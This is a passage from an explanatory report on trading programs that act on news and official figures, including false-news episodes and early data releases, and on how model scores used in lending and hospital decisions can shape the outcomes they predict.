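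In other markets the overlap was obvious from the start. Japan's large banks all owned government bonds in 2003, so when they wanted to sell, they could not simply sell to each other. Similarity between firms matters little where a few of them handle most of the trading. Packer and Wooldridge report that several dealers in the US interest-rate swap market exceeded their risk limits in the summer of 2003 and cut back. One or two of them were enough to make the whole market hard to trade in.

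## Programs that trade on the text of the news

A program that trades on news can send an order within a second of publication, before anyone has had time to read the article, whereas a bank usually has hours or days to sell after its risk model raises a forecast. These programs mostly read news rather than forecasts, but their trades show how quickly and reliably a machine acts on published text, provided researchers can distinguish them from trades by people reacting to the same news.

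### From article to order

Some news agencies sell machine-readable news, which comes with tags for the companies, people and events in each article. In 2013 a Thomson Reuters service scanned 50,000 news sources, identified who had done what, where, when and why, and sent the results to customers as code. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, this took less than a thousandth of a second.

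The next step is to match the article to a company and work out whether the news is good or bad for it. RavenPack, which sells such analysis, did this for articles on the Dow Jones Newswire, as von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) explain in *First to "Read" the News*. Its software gave each company in an article a relevance score from 0 to 100. In a takeover story, the buyer would score 100 and a bank that only advised on the deal about 20. RavenPack advised customers to ignore scores below 90, and share prices showed no reaction to articles with lower scores. A separate sentiment score ran from 0 for bad news to 100 for good. Subscribers received both scores about 0.3 seconds after the article appeared.

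Cruder systems only look for words. Irene Aldridge, a consultant to hedge funds, told the newspaper Dawn that many of the funds counted positive and negative words without any filter. Rich Brown of Thomson Reuters said that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered selling, but that even the slowest computer would detect them alongside "White House". Such a combination is a trigger, like the rating thresholds in loan contracts, but its owner can change it at any time and nobody else knows what it is.

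Two filters can stop the order at this point. A novelty filter screens out news that traders already know. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) describes rough signs of stale news used by the economist Paul Tetlock, such as another story about the company in the past week or heavy coverage in the past month. Tetlock found that price moves after stale news were more likely to reverse. A source filter ranks publishers, so a program might trade on a Dow Jones headline alone but wait for a social media post to be confirmed. Thomson Reuters left this ranking to its customers, although it excluded Twitter from its feed because too many posts were useless.

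Language models have mainly made these programs better at interpreting text. A program that counts words may score "avoids bankruptcy" as bad news because of the word "bankruptcy". The language models of 2026 rarely make that mistake. They can also identify which of two companies a sentence is about, detect that an article's details don't fit its date, or compare a report with the interview it cites. But no model can detect a plausible, well-written false report from the text alone. A large model also takes far longer to produce an answer than a simple program takes to look up a word. A firm competing on speed may therefore let the simple program trade first and use the model to check the trade afterwards. Trading firms keep their programs secret, so outsiders can't tell how common this is.

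### What RavenPack's mistakes revealed

When a share price jumps after good news, it is hard to tell how much of the jump programs caused, because people would have bought the shares anyway. Von Beschwitz and colleagues used RavenPack's errors to isolate the programs' effect.

RavenPack launched its fast service in April 2009 and had released two improved versions by September 2012. It also ran each version on old articles going back to 2004. This gave the researchers two scores for every article, the one that subscribers had received at the time and a more accurate one from the latest software. People reading the article itself did not see either score. If two articles were equally important but only one had received a high relevance score at the time, any difference in how prices reacted to them in the first few seconds probably came from trades by RavenPack's subscribers.

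The main test used articles that the latest software rated as highly relevant, some of which the older software had missed. The researchers measured how much of the price movement in the two minutes after publication came in the first five seconds, when a person could hardly have read the article and traded on it. This share averaged about 13%, and was 1.3 percentage points higher when the older software had scored the article correctly. The share of trading volume in the first five seconds, which averaged about 5.5%, was also half a percentage point higher for those articles.

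The two groups of articles might have differed in some other way, so von Beschwitz and colleagues repeated the test on articles from 2004 to March 2009, before the service existed, and found no significant difference. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been much less convincing, because high-speed trading of every kind was growing at the time.

A correct relevance score moved the price only about 0.45 basis points further in the direction of the sentiment score within five seconds, or less than half a cent on a $100 share. But this is an average over more than 320,000 article-company pairs, and it covers only one supplier. Programs that used other services, or that the trading firms had written themselves, would add to the effect.

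The older software also made the opposite mistake, giving a high relevance score to articles that barely concerned the company. Prices at first moved about as much as they did after relevant articles. They began to reverse after about 30 seconds, enough time for a fast human trader to read the article, and most of the move had disappeared after two minutes. The reversal was about as large as the initial move, but the evidence for it is weaker because it was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were few such articles. In the published version of the paper, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) call these distortions small and say the market corrected them quickly.

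The gap between buying and selling prices widened more after articles that RavenPack had scored correctly, probably because other traders were protecting themselves against the risk of dealing in those seconds with a subscriber who had the news first.

Prices also followed RavenPack's new sentiment scores more strongly in industries where its scores had predicted price moves well over the previous six months. A one-standard-deviation increase in past accuracy raised the effect by between 57% and 100%. A publisher can therefore lose its influence over trading programs by being wrong, although the programs may take months to adjust. By contrast, the clause in a loan contract applies whether or not the rating agency has been right before.

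In a later version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) found the largest effect for press releases, which are timely and easy for software to interpret. Companies write press releases themselves, so they have a reason to choose their words with the software in mind.

### Three false stories

RavenPack's errors were small and frequent. Large errors are rare, and each one tests a different part of the process.

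In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that United Airlines' parent company had filed for bankruptcy. On 7 September 2008, the Sun-Sentinel newspaper's website linked to the article in a list of popular stories. Google told Out-Law News that its news program had indexed the story as new because of that link and the current date on the page.

The next morning, an employee of a financial information company found the article while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for traders at about 10:53. According to Carvalho and colleagues, United's shares, then at $11.85, started to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3 at 11:00. The headline appeared on Bloomberg's news terminals only around 11:03. The price had climbed back to about $8 by 11:07, when Nasdaq halted trading. Bloomberg published United's denial at 11:16.

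A program made the first mistake by misdating the article, but a person passed the mistake on. People had four minutes to read the summary before the fall, which was plenty, so the timing does not show that programs started the selling. Four other US airlines also lost between a quarter and a third of their value at their lowest points. A program that matched the article only to United would have had no reason to sell the others, so some of that selling probably came from people or from programs that follow prices.

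Recovery took much longer than the crash. United's shares ended the day 11.2% down, although by then everyone could have known that the story was six years old. Carvalho and colleagues estimated where the price should have been from the movements of the stock market, airline shares and oil. United's price was still unusually far below that estimate after three trading sessions and caught up on the seventh day. The exact day of recovery is uncertain, because the model explained only about 40% of the normal variation in United's returns and Lehman Brothers collapsed a week after the false story. But adding a measure of the health of US banks hardly changed the result, and the researchers found no support for any of the explanations they tried for the slow recovery.

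A novelty filter that compares an article with the past week's news can't catch a story from 2002. But this story gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12, so a program that checked the figure against the current price could have stopped the order. A modern language model could make the same check without a special rule.

On 10 October 2017 Dow Jones Newswires falsely reported that Google was buying Apple for $9 billion, a tiny fraction of Apple's value. iMediaEthics' *Dow Jones posts fake news about Google buying Apple* (2017) lists other headlines, including "Google Says Yay" and a claim that Steve Jobs had suggested the deal in his will. Dow Jones blamed a technical error. Its statement, printed in IBTimes UK's *Dow Jones runs fake news story about Google buying Apple*, said that the headlines ran between 9:34 and 9:36 am.

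A source filter could not have caught these headlines because they came from one of the most trusted feeds. Only a plausibility check could have, such as comparing the deal's price with Apple's market value. PYMNTS reported that Apple's shares rose briefly to $158 before settling around $156, and suggested that programs might have been responsible. But City AM's *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* described the shares as mostly unmoved.

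A move of just over 1% at that time of day is weak evidence that programs bought Apple on the headline, because US share trading opens at 9:30 and prices tend to jump around in the first few minutes. Von Beschwitz and colleagues excluded the first 20 minutes of trading from their study. If programs did buy, they bought too little to move the price for long.

On 7 April 2025, as markets fell after the US announced new tariffs, posts on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. They attributed this to his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, who had given an interview that morning. Euronews (2025) found that the posts misrepresented his comments. It traced the claim to an account with about 800 followers, but NBC News found what appeared to be the first post on a different account, at 10:11 am.

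The claim spread when "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated it. The business channel CNBC then put it on screen, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. According to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025), the value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. According to Fortune (2025), the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose by more than 7%, then lost nearly all of that gain after the White House denied the claim.

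CNBC told NBC News that it had aired the claim while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". So share prices were already moving when the banner appeared. Reporters looked for a reason, found the rumour and broadcast it, which gave traders a new reason to buy. Programs may have traded at any stage, but people alone could have produced the same sequence, and the published timeline doesn't show who bought first.

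Source filters would have performed worst in this episode. A program that accepted any account with a verification tick would have acted on the first posts, since both accounts Euronews examined had one. A stricter program that waited for two established news organisations would have acted a little later, when Reuters followed CNBC, although both reports came from the same rumour. A language model would have found nothing odd in the wording and would have needed to check the interview itself. Two days later the US announced a 90-day pause that excluded China, so by then even a check against events would have made the report look right.

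### The AP hoax of April 2013

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted, "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The S&P 500 fell by 0.9%, temporarily losing about $136 billion in value, according to The Week's *How Twitter fueled a market swoon*. Oil also fell, while gold and US government bonds rose.

Baldauf and Mollner (2016) reconstructed the sequence in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, using data from the Toronto Stock Exchange. The table adds times from Dawn, from a news report in Carrier Management (2013) and from Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013), which includes an analysis by the market data firm Nanex.

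| New York time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:07:50 pm | False post appears | Baldauf and Mollner |
| About 1:08:05 | First high-frequency traders react | Fortune, from Nanex |
| About 1:10 | Share prices reach their low | Baldauf and Mollner |
| 1:10:02 | AP reporter posts that hackers have taken over the account | Baldauf and Mollner |
| 1:11 | Analytics firm Dataminr warns clients of a probable hack | Carrier Management |
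| 1:18 | Dow Jones index has regained all its losses | Dawn |

Many press reports blamed programs that scan for keywords. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013), in the Wall Street Journal, stated as fact that such a program had started the selling in response to words like "explosion" and "White House". Programmers and traders told Rogow that the program might have belonged to a fairly small firm, since a computer science student could write one in a day, and that larger firms' programs would then have followed the falling price. But he also reported that regulators had failed to identify any firm whose program had started the selling.

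Joe Fox, the founder of an online broker, told Dawn that the selling was too fast for people to have done it. But prices took more than two minutes to fall by 1%, which is long enough for a human trader to read a 12-word message and sell. Programs that only follow prices could also have produced the fastest part of the fall without processing the post.

Eric Hunsader, who ran Nanex, thought that people had traded first. He found no reaction from high-frequency firms until 15 seconds after the post, whereas most trading programs respond to new data within milliseconds. He said that most programs that use news respond only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. In his account, programs joined in once the price started to fall, and many others stopped trading. He estimated that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds.

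The 15-second delay is the best evidence in the dispute, but it is not conclusive. Baldauf and Mollner could not be sure that Twitter's clock matched the Toronto exchange's, so they started their own measurements ten seconds before the recorded time of the post. If Nanex's data were off by a few seconds, the response would still have taken far longer than milliseconds, but the exact delay would be uncertain. A crude program could also have been slow if it checked Twitter only every few seconds or waited until enough people had repeated the post. Users retweeted it 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to a count in Gambini's *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (2015).

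The evidence that programs withdrew is better than the evidence about who sold first. ITIF's *Robo Trades Distort Markets Impact on Investor Confidence* (2013) quotes a person at a trading firm who told CNBC that computers had mostly cancelled their offers to buy and had not started the selling. With fewer offers to buy, even modest sales lower the price. Carrier Management also reported the withdrawal, and added that the fall set off automatic stop-loss orders, which led to more selling.

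The Toronto data fit this description. Baldauf and Mollner studied traders who post offers and wait for others to accept them. They compared brokers with fast clients to brokers with slow clients, allowing for how much each had traded that morning. In the half-minute around the post, a faster broker's clients had about 12 fewer lots of offers accepted per second (a lot is usually 100 shares). From then until 1:10 they had about 46 more. Fast traders apparently cancelled their old offers before anyone could take advantage of them, then returned at the new prices. The slower traders were left to buy at outdated prices. The comparison depends heavily on the only two of the 90 brokers at the fast end of the scale, and it does not identify the first seller.

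On balance, Hunsader's account is more convincing than the claim that keyword programs started the crash. Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford are more cautious, arguing in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the programs' secrecy and the event's speed make causal claims difficult. Someone with individual firms' trading records could settle the matter by checking who sold between 1:07:50 and 1:08:05 and whether programs placed the orders.

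Rogow describes some traders whose software looked for confirmation from other news organisations and shut itself off when it found none. The wording could also have raised suspicion. Emmett Kilduff of the analytics firm Eagle Intel told Carrier Management that AP's style was to write "President Obama" or "Obama", never "Barack Obama". A language model could check wording against AP's style today, but a hacker could also use one to copy that style.

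Share prices recovered fully within about ten minutes, and the recovery had begun before Dataminr's warning reached its clients. Investors whose stop-loss orders had executed near the low did not get their shares back at the sale price.

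## Trading in the milliseconds after official releases

Scheduled official figures, such as the monthly jobs numbers that Hunsader mentioned, are especially easy for a trading program to use. Traders know the release time to the second, the number always arrives in the same format, and surveys of economists show in advance what the market expects. The program doesn't have to interpret any text, only calculate the surprise, which is the published figure minus the expected one.

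Jobs and inflation figures describe the past, but some official releases are forecasts, including the US government's crop estimates, central bankers' interest-rate projections and fiscal watchdogs' budget forecasts. A program can trade on these in the same way, and the trading might still change the outcomes they forecast.

### From the figure to the order

Researchers put surprises in different figures on one scale:

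surprise = (published figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation of past gaps between the two

In *Rent Seeking by Low Latency Traders* (2016), Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur estimated how much US share prices moved in response to a surprise of 1, from five minutes before a release to five minutes after it. The largest response was 0.30%, to the number of new jobs.

Suppose economists expect 150,000 new jobs, the standard deviation of past gaps is 75,000, and futures on the S&P 500 share index trade at 2,000.

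1. Before 8:30 am, the program stores these numbers and the 0.30% response.
2. At 8:30 it receives the figure, 225,000, as tagged data. The surprise is (225,000 − 150,000) ÷ 75,000 = 1.
3. It multiplies 1 by 0.30% and arrives at a new price of 2,006.
4. It sends an order to buy at any price up to 2,005.

Each contract pays $50 per index point. If the estimate is right, a program that buys at 2,000 gains $300 per contract before fees, and one that buys at 2,005 gains $50. The order's price limit stops a slow program from buying after the price has moved.

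The 0.30% estimate comes from past data and can go out of date. Strong jobs figures can lower share prices if traders expect the central bank to raise interest rates in response, and a program using the old estimate would then buy when it should sell.

### How fast and for how much

Chordia and colleagues started with 27 regular US releases and kept the 18 that moved share prices. Between 2008 and 2014, the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 responded to these releases within 100 milliseconds. People need about 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal. In the published version (Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur, 2018), they put the response at five milliseconds.

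Releases of consumer price inflation and an index of leading indicators moved share prices over ten minutes but had no significant effect in the first ten seconds. Either these figures were not available in machine-readable form or fast traders did not think them important.

The profits were smaller than press coverage had suggested. The table gives the 2016 version's estimates of the average combined profit of all traders who traded in the direction of the surprise.

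| Year | S&P 500 fund, per release | S&P 500 futures, per release |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 (futures from July) | $38,000 | $165,000 |
| 2012 | $24,000 | $62,000 |
| 2013 | $5,000 | $21,000 |
| 2014 | None | $9,000 |

The published abstract is more cautious about the trend and reports only that profits did not grow as reactions became faster.

Competition probably explains the small profits. In the first quarter of a second after a release, the best available buying or selling price for the fund changed about 500 times. The firms that post those prices also read the figures, so they left few outdated offers for others to take. A price can therefore respond to a figure with little trading.

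One company spent $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that shortened the round trip for messages by three milliseconds. The 18 releases come out at most about 270 times a year. At the overall average of $50,000 each, trading on them in the futures contract would earn all traders combined about $13 million a year, which would take more than 20 years to cover the cost of the cable. Firms that pay for such speed must mostly be recovering the cost through other trades.

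### The index that went on sale two seconds early

From 2007 to mid-2013, Thomson Reuters sold early access to the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, which is based on a telephone survey of households. The general release was at 9:55:00 am, but a small group of high-speed traders paid to receive the number two seconds earlier.

In *Early peek advantage?*, Hu, Pan and Wang (2017) found that traders used hardly any of the two seconds. In the first second, they traded an average of 2,855 S&P 500 futures contracts, compared with 87 on days without news. The price fell by 0.10% in that second after bad surprises and rose by 0.07% after good ones. At least 85% of the move came within 200 milliseconds. By 9:55:00 the price had stopped drifting, so the public traded at a price that already reflected the news.

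To see whether early access caused this, Hu and colleagues compared the sentiment index with a business survey that nobody received early. A typical surprise in either one moved the price by just over 8 basis points in the first second. After the business survey, the price moved another 3 basis points over the next four seconds, but it didn't after the sentiment index. When Thomson Reuters stopped selling early access, the price began to drift in the same way after the sentiment index. Early access had made the price settle a few seconds sooner, which matters almost only to people trading in those seconds.

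Researchers disagree about whether anyone lost money. Hu and colleagues argue that the fast traders dealt mostly with each other. Chordia and colleagues found no extra profit from early access compared with other releases. But Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that traders in individual Nasdaq shares who accepted other people's offers during the two seconds earned substantial profits.

Both results could be right, because slower traders are more likely to leave outdated offers in a single company's shares than in one of the world's busiest futures contracts. The reassuring result also assumes that other investors knew about the arrangement and could stay out of the market for two seconds, but press reports at the time suggested that many did not know about it.

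Traders could also gain an advantage from leaks, as distinct from speed. *Can information be locked-up?* (Bernile, Hu and Tang, 2014) found signs of informed trading before the Federal Reserve's interest-rate announcements, during "lockups" in which reporters had the news but could not yet publish it.

### Crop forecasts

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) forecasts the size of each harvest months in advance. Researchers calculate the surprise in a forecast by comparing the USDA's number with a survey of private forecasters, according to Virginia Tech's *Are Markets "Surprised" by USDA Information?*

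Until 2012, the Chicago Board of Trade halted trading in the morning, when the most important reports came out, so traders had hours to study them. After the exchange dropped the halt that year, they could trade the moment a report appeared.

Adjemian and Irwin (2018), in *USDA Announcement Effects in Real-Time*, compared grain futures before and after the end of the trading halt around USDA reports. After it ended, prices swung sharply following a report, and traders at first had more trouble telling important reports from unimportant ones. These differences faded within minutes. In both periods, the market took nearly the same amount of trading time to absorb the news, and prices followed a similar path.

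This is fairly good evidence that speed affects the first few minutes much more than where the price settles. It isn't conclusive, because nobody can observe how the same report would have moved prices under the other arrangement. The gap between buying and selling prices, which is another cost to traders, widens just before a report and takes about 20 minutes to narrow again, according to studies reviewed in Virginia Tech's *How Long Does the Market Reaction Last?*.

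The USDA also had a problem with early access. Reporters received its reports in a lockup 90 minutes before the noon release, and news agencies then sent them out at noon over fast lines. South China Morning Post's *New way of releasing US crop data unleashes an arms race* reported that the USDA's own release took about two seconds longer to reach the public. The USDA told Feedstuffs that traders made deals worth millions of dollars in the first second or two, before anyone relying on the public version could act.

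In August 2018 the USDA began releasing its reports to reporters at the same time as everyone else. In *The impact of the change in USDA announcement release procedures*, Indriawan, Martinez and Tse (2021) found no significant change in volatility, liquidity or high-frequency trading around the reports. The reform may still have changed which firms profited in the first two seconds, which those measures would not detect.

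Trading on a crop forecast can do little to change the harvest. By August the crop is in the ground, and a higher price can at most persuade farmers to spend more on protecting it or to harvest a poor field they would have abandoned. Trading can more easily make forecasts of demand wrong. The USDA's monthly supply and demand report also forecasts exports and year-end stocks, and a jump in the price makes foreign buyers look for other suppliers. If the USDA forecast a small harvest without allowing for this, its export forecast would be too high.

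Adjemian and Jo's *Agricultural Supply News as Exogenous Shocks to the Macroeconomy* found that news of a poor US harvest raises crop prices and lowers grain exports. But exports would fall after a poor harvest even if the USDA published nothing, because there would be less grain to sell. A better test of the forecast's own effect would be a case where the USDA forecast a poor harvest and the harvest turned out normal. Any sales lost in the meantime would be due to the forecast. Those losses would build up over weeks as buyers signed contracts elsewhere, so it would make little difference whether the futures price had moved in five milliseconds or five minutes.

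### Central bankers' forecasts of their own decisions

Four times a year, the members of the Fed's rate-setting committee publish projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and the interest rate they think appropriate. A program can subtract the expected rate from the median projection, as it would with a jobs figure.

The forecasters can make their interest-rate projection come true without the market's help, because they set the rate themselves. But traders can affect whether the other projections come true. If traders demand higher bond yields in response to a higher projected rate, mortgages and company loans become more expensive before the Fed acts, which slows growth and inflation. Central bankers want some of this to happen, and *Real-time Price Discovery via Verbal Communication* (Gómez-Cram and Grotteria, 2021) describes communication as a way for them to manage expectations.

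In June 2026 the new Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection and began a review of the Fed's communications, according to *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026). If the Fed stops publishing these projections, trading programs will have to rely more on what its officials say, which is harder to compare numerically with what markets expected.

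Before the Fed's meeting on 31 July 2019, traders expected an interest rate cut of 0.35 percentage points on average, because some expected a quarter point and others half a point. At 2 pm the Fed announced a cut of 0.25 points, so the surprise was 0.10 points. At 2:37 the then chairman, Jerome Powell, told reporters that the committee saw the cut as a "mid-cycle adjustment to policy". No survey had asked economists to forecast that phrase, but traders took it to mean that no series of cuts would follow, and prices moved again.

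Gómez-Cram and Grotteria split recordings of the press conferences into clips of about three seconds, transcribed them with speech-recognition software and matched the words to market prices. Prices moved most in the minutes when the chair explained changes to the written statement. They also tended to move in the same direction as after the statement, with a correlation of 0.44 for the S&P 500. A simple trading rule based on this pattern would have been highly profitable.

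The pattern did not last beyond the period covered by the 2021 study, which ends in January 2020. Narain and Sangani extended the record to March 2024 in *The Market Impact of Fed Communications*. They found that from the start of the pandemic, prices tended to move in the opposite direction during the press conference, so the same rule would have tended to lose money. Volatility, measured by squared share-price returns, was also about three times as high during Powell's press conferences as during those of his two predecessors. Narain and Sangani attribute at least part of the change to Powell's choice of words when answering questions.

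Neither study identifies who was trading. Narain and Sangani measured prices minute by minute, and a minute is long enough for someone watching the broadcast to trade. Their results show that markets respond to particular sentences, but they aren't evidence that programs respond first.

### The UK budget forecast that came out early

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes its forecast of the economy and the public finances when the chancellor finishes the Budget speech. On 26 November 2025, anyone who knew or guessed the forecast's web address, which followed the pattern of earlier reports, could download it about two hours early (BBC, 2025).

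The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reconstructed the events from server logs in *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026):

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:24 pm, 25 November | Someone's software starts requesting the address every 60 to 90 seconds, with two long pauses |
| 11:35:17 am, 26 November | First full download, from an address that the software had used |
| 11:41 am | Reuters sends its first alert, after 13 downloads |
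| 12:07 pm | The OBR's web developer renames the file, after 20,547 full downloads |
| 1:38 pm | The chancellor finishes speaking, the planned moment of release |

A program almost certainly found the file. Reuters sent its first alert almost six minutes after the first download, so the response was much slower than after a jobs report. The logs record only downloads, so they can't show whether anyone traded on the forecast during those minutes.

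One easily calculated surprise was the government's headroom, its margin for error under its main budget rule. The forecast put it at £22 billion, while investors had expected £15 billion, according to Trading Economics' *UK 10-Year Gilt Yield Rise on Early OBR Report*. Good news about the public finances should lower the yield on government bonds, and Jackson (2025), in *Gilts swing as Budget reveals more fiscal headroom but growth downgrades*, reported that the ten-year yield fell from 4.500% to 4.419% within minutes.

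The yield then climbed again, to 4.55% according to Trading Economics. The same document contained weaker growth for 2026 and slightly higher inflation, and ING pointed to the lack of tax rises in the near term. By mid-afternoon yields were 0.03 to 0.08 percentage points lower on the day, according to MNI's *Gilts Bull Flatten As Reeves Passes Short-Term Fiscal Hurdle* (2025). A fiscal forecast contains too many figures that affect bond prices for a program to rely on headroom alone. A program that bought bonds on that figure would have been right for a few minutes, then probably wrong, then right again.

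The unexpected timing may have made the swings worse. Dealers can protect themselves before a crop report by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, but they had no reason to do so at 11:35. But early access does not always disturb the market. The same fault had exposed the OBR's March 2025 forecast, and Reuters sent alerts from it while the chancellor was still speaking. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) found no evidence that the OBR, the Treasury or other news organisations noticed.

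The market can change the OBR's forecasts through bond yields. The Treasury's review lists yields among the inputs to each new forecast, and they also determine the interest the government pays on new debt. If the government sold £300 billion of bonds in a year at yields 0.08 percentage points lower, it would save about £240 million a year in interest, or roughly 1% of the £22 billion headroom.

A larger, longer-lasting move would matter much more. If a bad forecast raised yields by one percentage point for four years, and the government sold £300 billion of bonds each year, its annual interest bill would be £12 billion higher by the end. That would use up more than half of the headroom and make the bad forecast look more accurate. But the government pays the yield at the time it sells each bond, so a swing that reverses within minutes affects its interest costs only if it is selling bonds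 at that moment.

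## Model scores that feed automated decisions about people

Banks, hospitals and schools also forecast what will happen to individual people, often thousands at a time. A lender's model estimates an applicant's chance of default, and a hospital's model estimates a patient's chance of going into shock. The process usually has five steps:

1. The model takes in facts about a person, called features, such as past missed payments.
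2. It turns them into a score.
3. A program compares the score with one or more cut-offs.
4. The result sets off an action, such as refusing a loan, raising its price, blocking a card payment or sounding an alarm.
5. The institution records what happens next and uses the record to train the next model.

The model therefore learns from outcomes that its own scores helped to produce, though this can take years. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, for example, predicted which pupils would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system's 2020–21 model for eighth-graders learned from pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores are available from 2013–14 onwards, so schools had received warnings about pupils in three of those five years.

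### Expensive loans and successful alarms

As in the earlier bank example, a high default score can help cause the default by raising the interest rate. On a $20,000 loan over five years, the monthly payment is $387 at 6% interest and $486 at 16%.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, describe this effect with a simple formula:

outcome = g(X) + α × forecast

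Here g(X) is the part of the default rate that depends on the borrower's features, and α is the strength of the forecast's effect on that rate. Suppose g(X) is 8% for a group of borrowers and α is 0.2. If the lender forecasts a default rate of 20%, the actual rate is 12%. The lender retrains its model and forecasts 12%, and the actual rate is then 10.4%. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 10%, which is accurate, but two of those ten percentage points come from the price the lender charges. These values are invented, and α is much harder to establish for real borrowers.

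A clinical alarm can have the opposite effect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the blood pressure stays up and the warning looks like a false alarm.

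Retraining the model on those results can cause the same alternation that the rescue clause caused for companies. If treatment cuts patients' risk from 40% to 20%, the retrained model forecasts 20%, and an alarm set to sound at 30% does not sound for the next similar patients.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a model whose pessimistic forecasts are self-fulfilling. A hospital uses it to ration ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and doesn't offer the treatment to anyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant gets a forecast of 9%, goes without ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model forecasts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell because it hasn't treated any new transplant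 patients with it.

### When harm makes a model look better

A hospital might not notice that acting on a model had harmed its patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the harm can improve the model's score on a common test of accuracy.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. It wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit more.

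Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Sixty of the slow-growing group survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40 of the fast-growing group survive with it and 20 without it. If the hospital starts using the model and withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, 20 more people die. Yet the model's score on the usual test, the AUC, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

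A fall in the AUC can equally be good news. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change means when the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model adds one yes-or-no feature:

| New policy | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat only patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
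| Treat only high-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat only high-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A check of calibration, meaning whether forecast percentages match actual ones, would work better in the radiotherapy example, where the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where the treatment has no effect.

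But if a hospital sees the mismatch and retrains the model, the new forecast will be 20%, which is accurate under the new policy, so calibration will no longer show any sign of harm. Survival can also change for unrelated reasons. A 2023 version of the paper therefore recommends a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients with those of caregivers who don't have it. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this isolates the model's effect, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

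These results come from proofs and simulations, not from observed patients. The simulations included harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average. Real doctors can also overrule a forecast, although many hospitals write cut-offs into their treatment protocols.

### The 620 cut-off in US mortgages

Mortgage lending has far better data on what happens at a cut-off. US lenders use the FICO score, which ranks people by their risk of missing a payment or worse over the next two years. It does not factor in income or assets. Nearly all scores are between 500 and 800, and higher scores mean lower risk.

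People with credit scores of 619 and 620 are almost equally risky, but lenders treated them very differently. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) studied securitised loans, which lenders sell to be pooled and resold to investors. A 2008 version of the paper covers more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans for which borrowers gave little proof of income or assets, there were about twice as many just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than that of loans just below, compared with an average default rate of 5%.

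Keys and colleagues attributed this to investors, who were more willing to buy loans with scores of at least 620. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower carefully, because someone else will bear any loss.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, traced the cut-off instead to instructions that lenders received from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most US mortgages. The 2011 version of their paper quotes a 1995 letter in which Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers who scored above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620.

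Both companies then built the cut-offs into the software that most lenders used. The software calculated risk smoothly from the score and other facts, but separate rules could override the result for borrowers below 620. It could only recommend approval, which usually ended the process, or refer the application to a person. An applicant with a score of 620 was therefore more likely than one with 619 to get a loan without close review or questions about savings, unusual income and past missed payments.

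Bubb and Kaufman's data included loans that lenders had kept, so they could check whether the share sold to investors jumped at the cut-off. For loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy:

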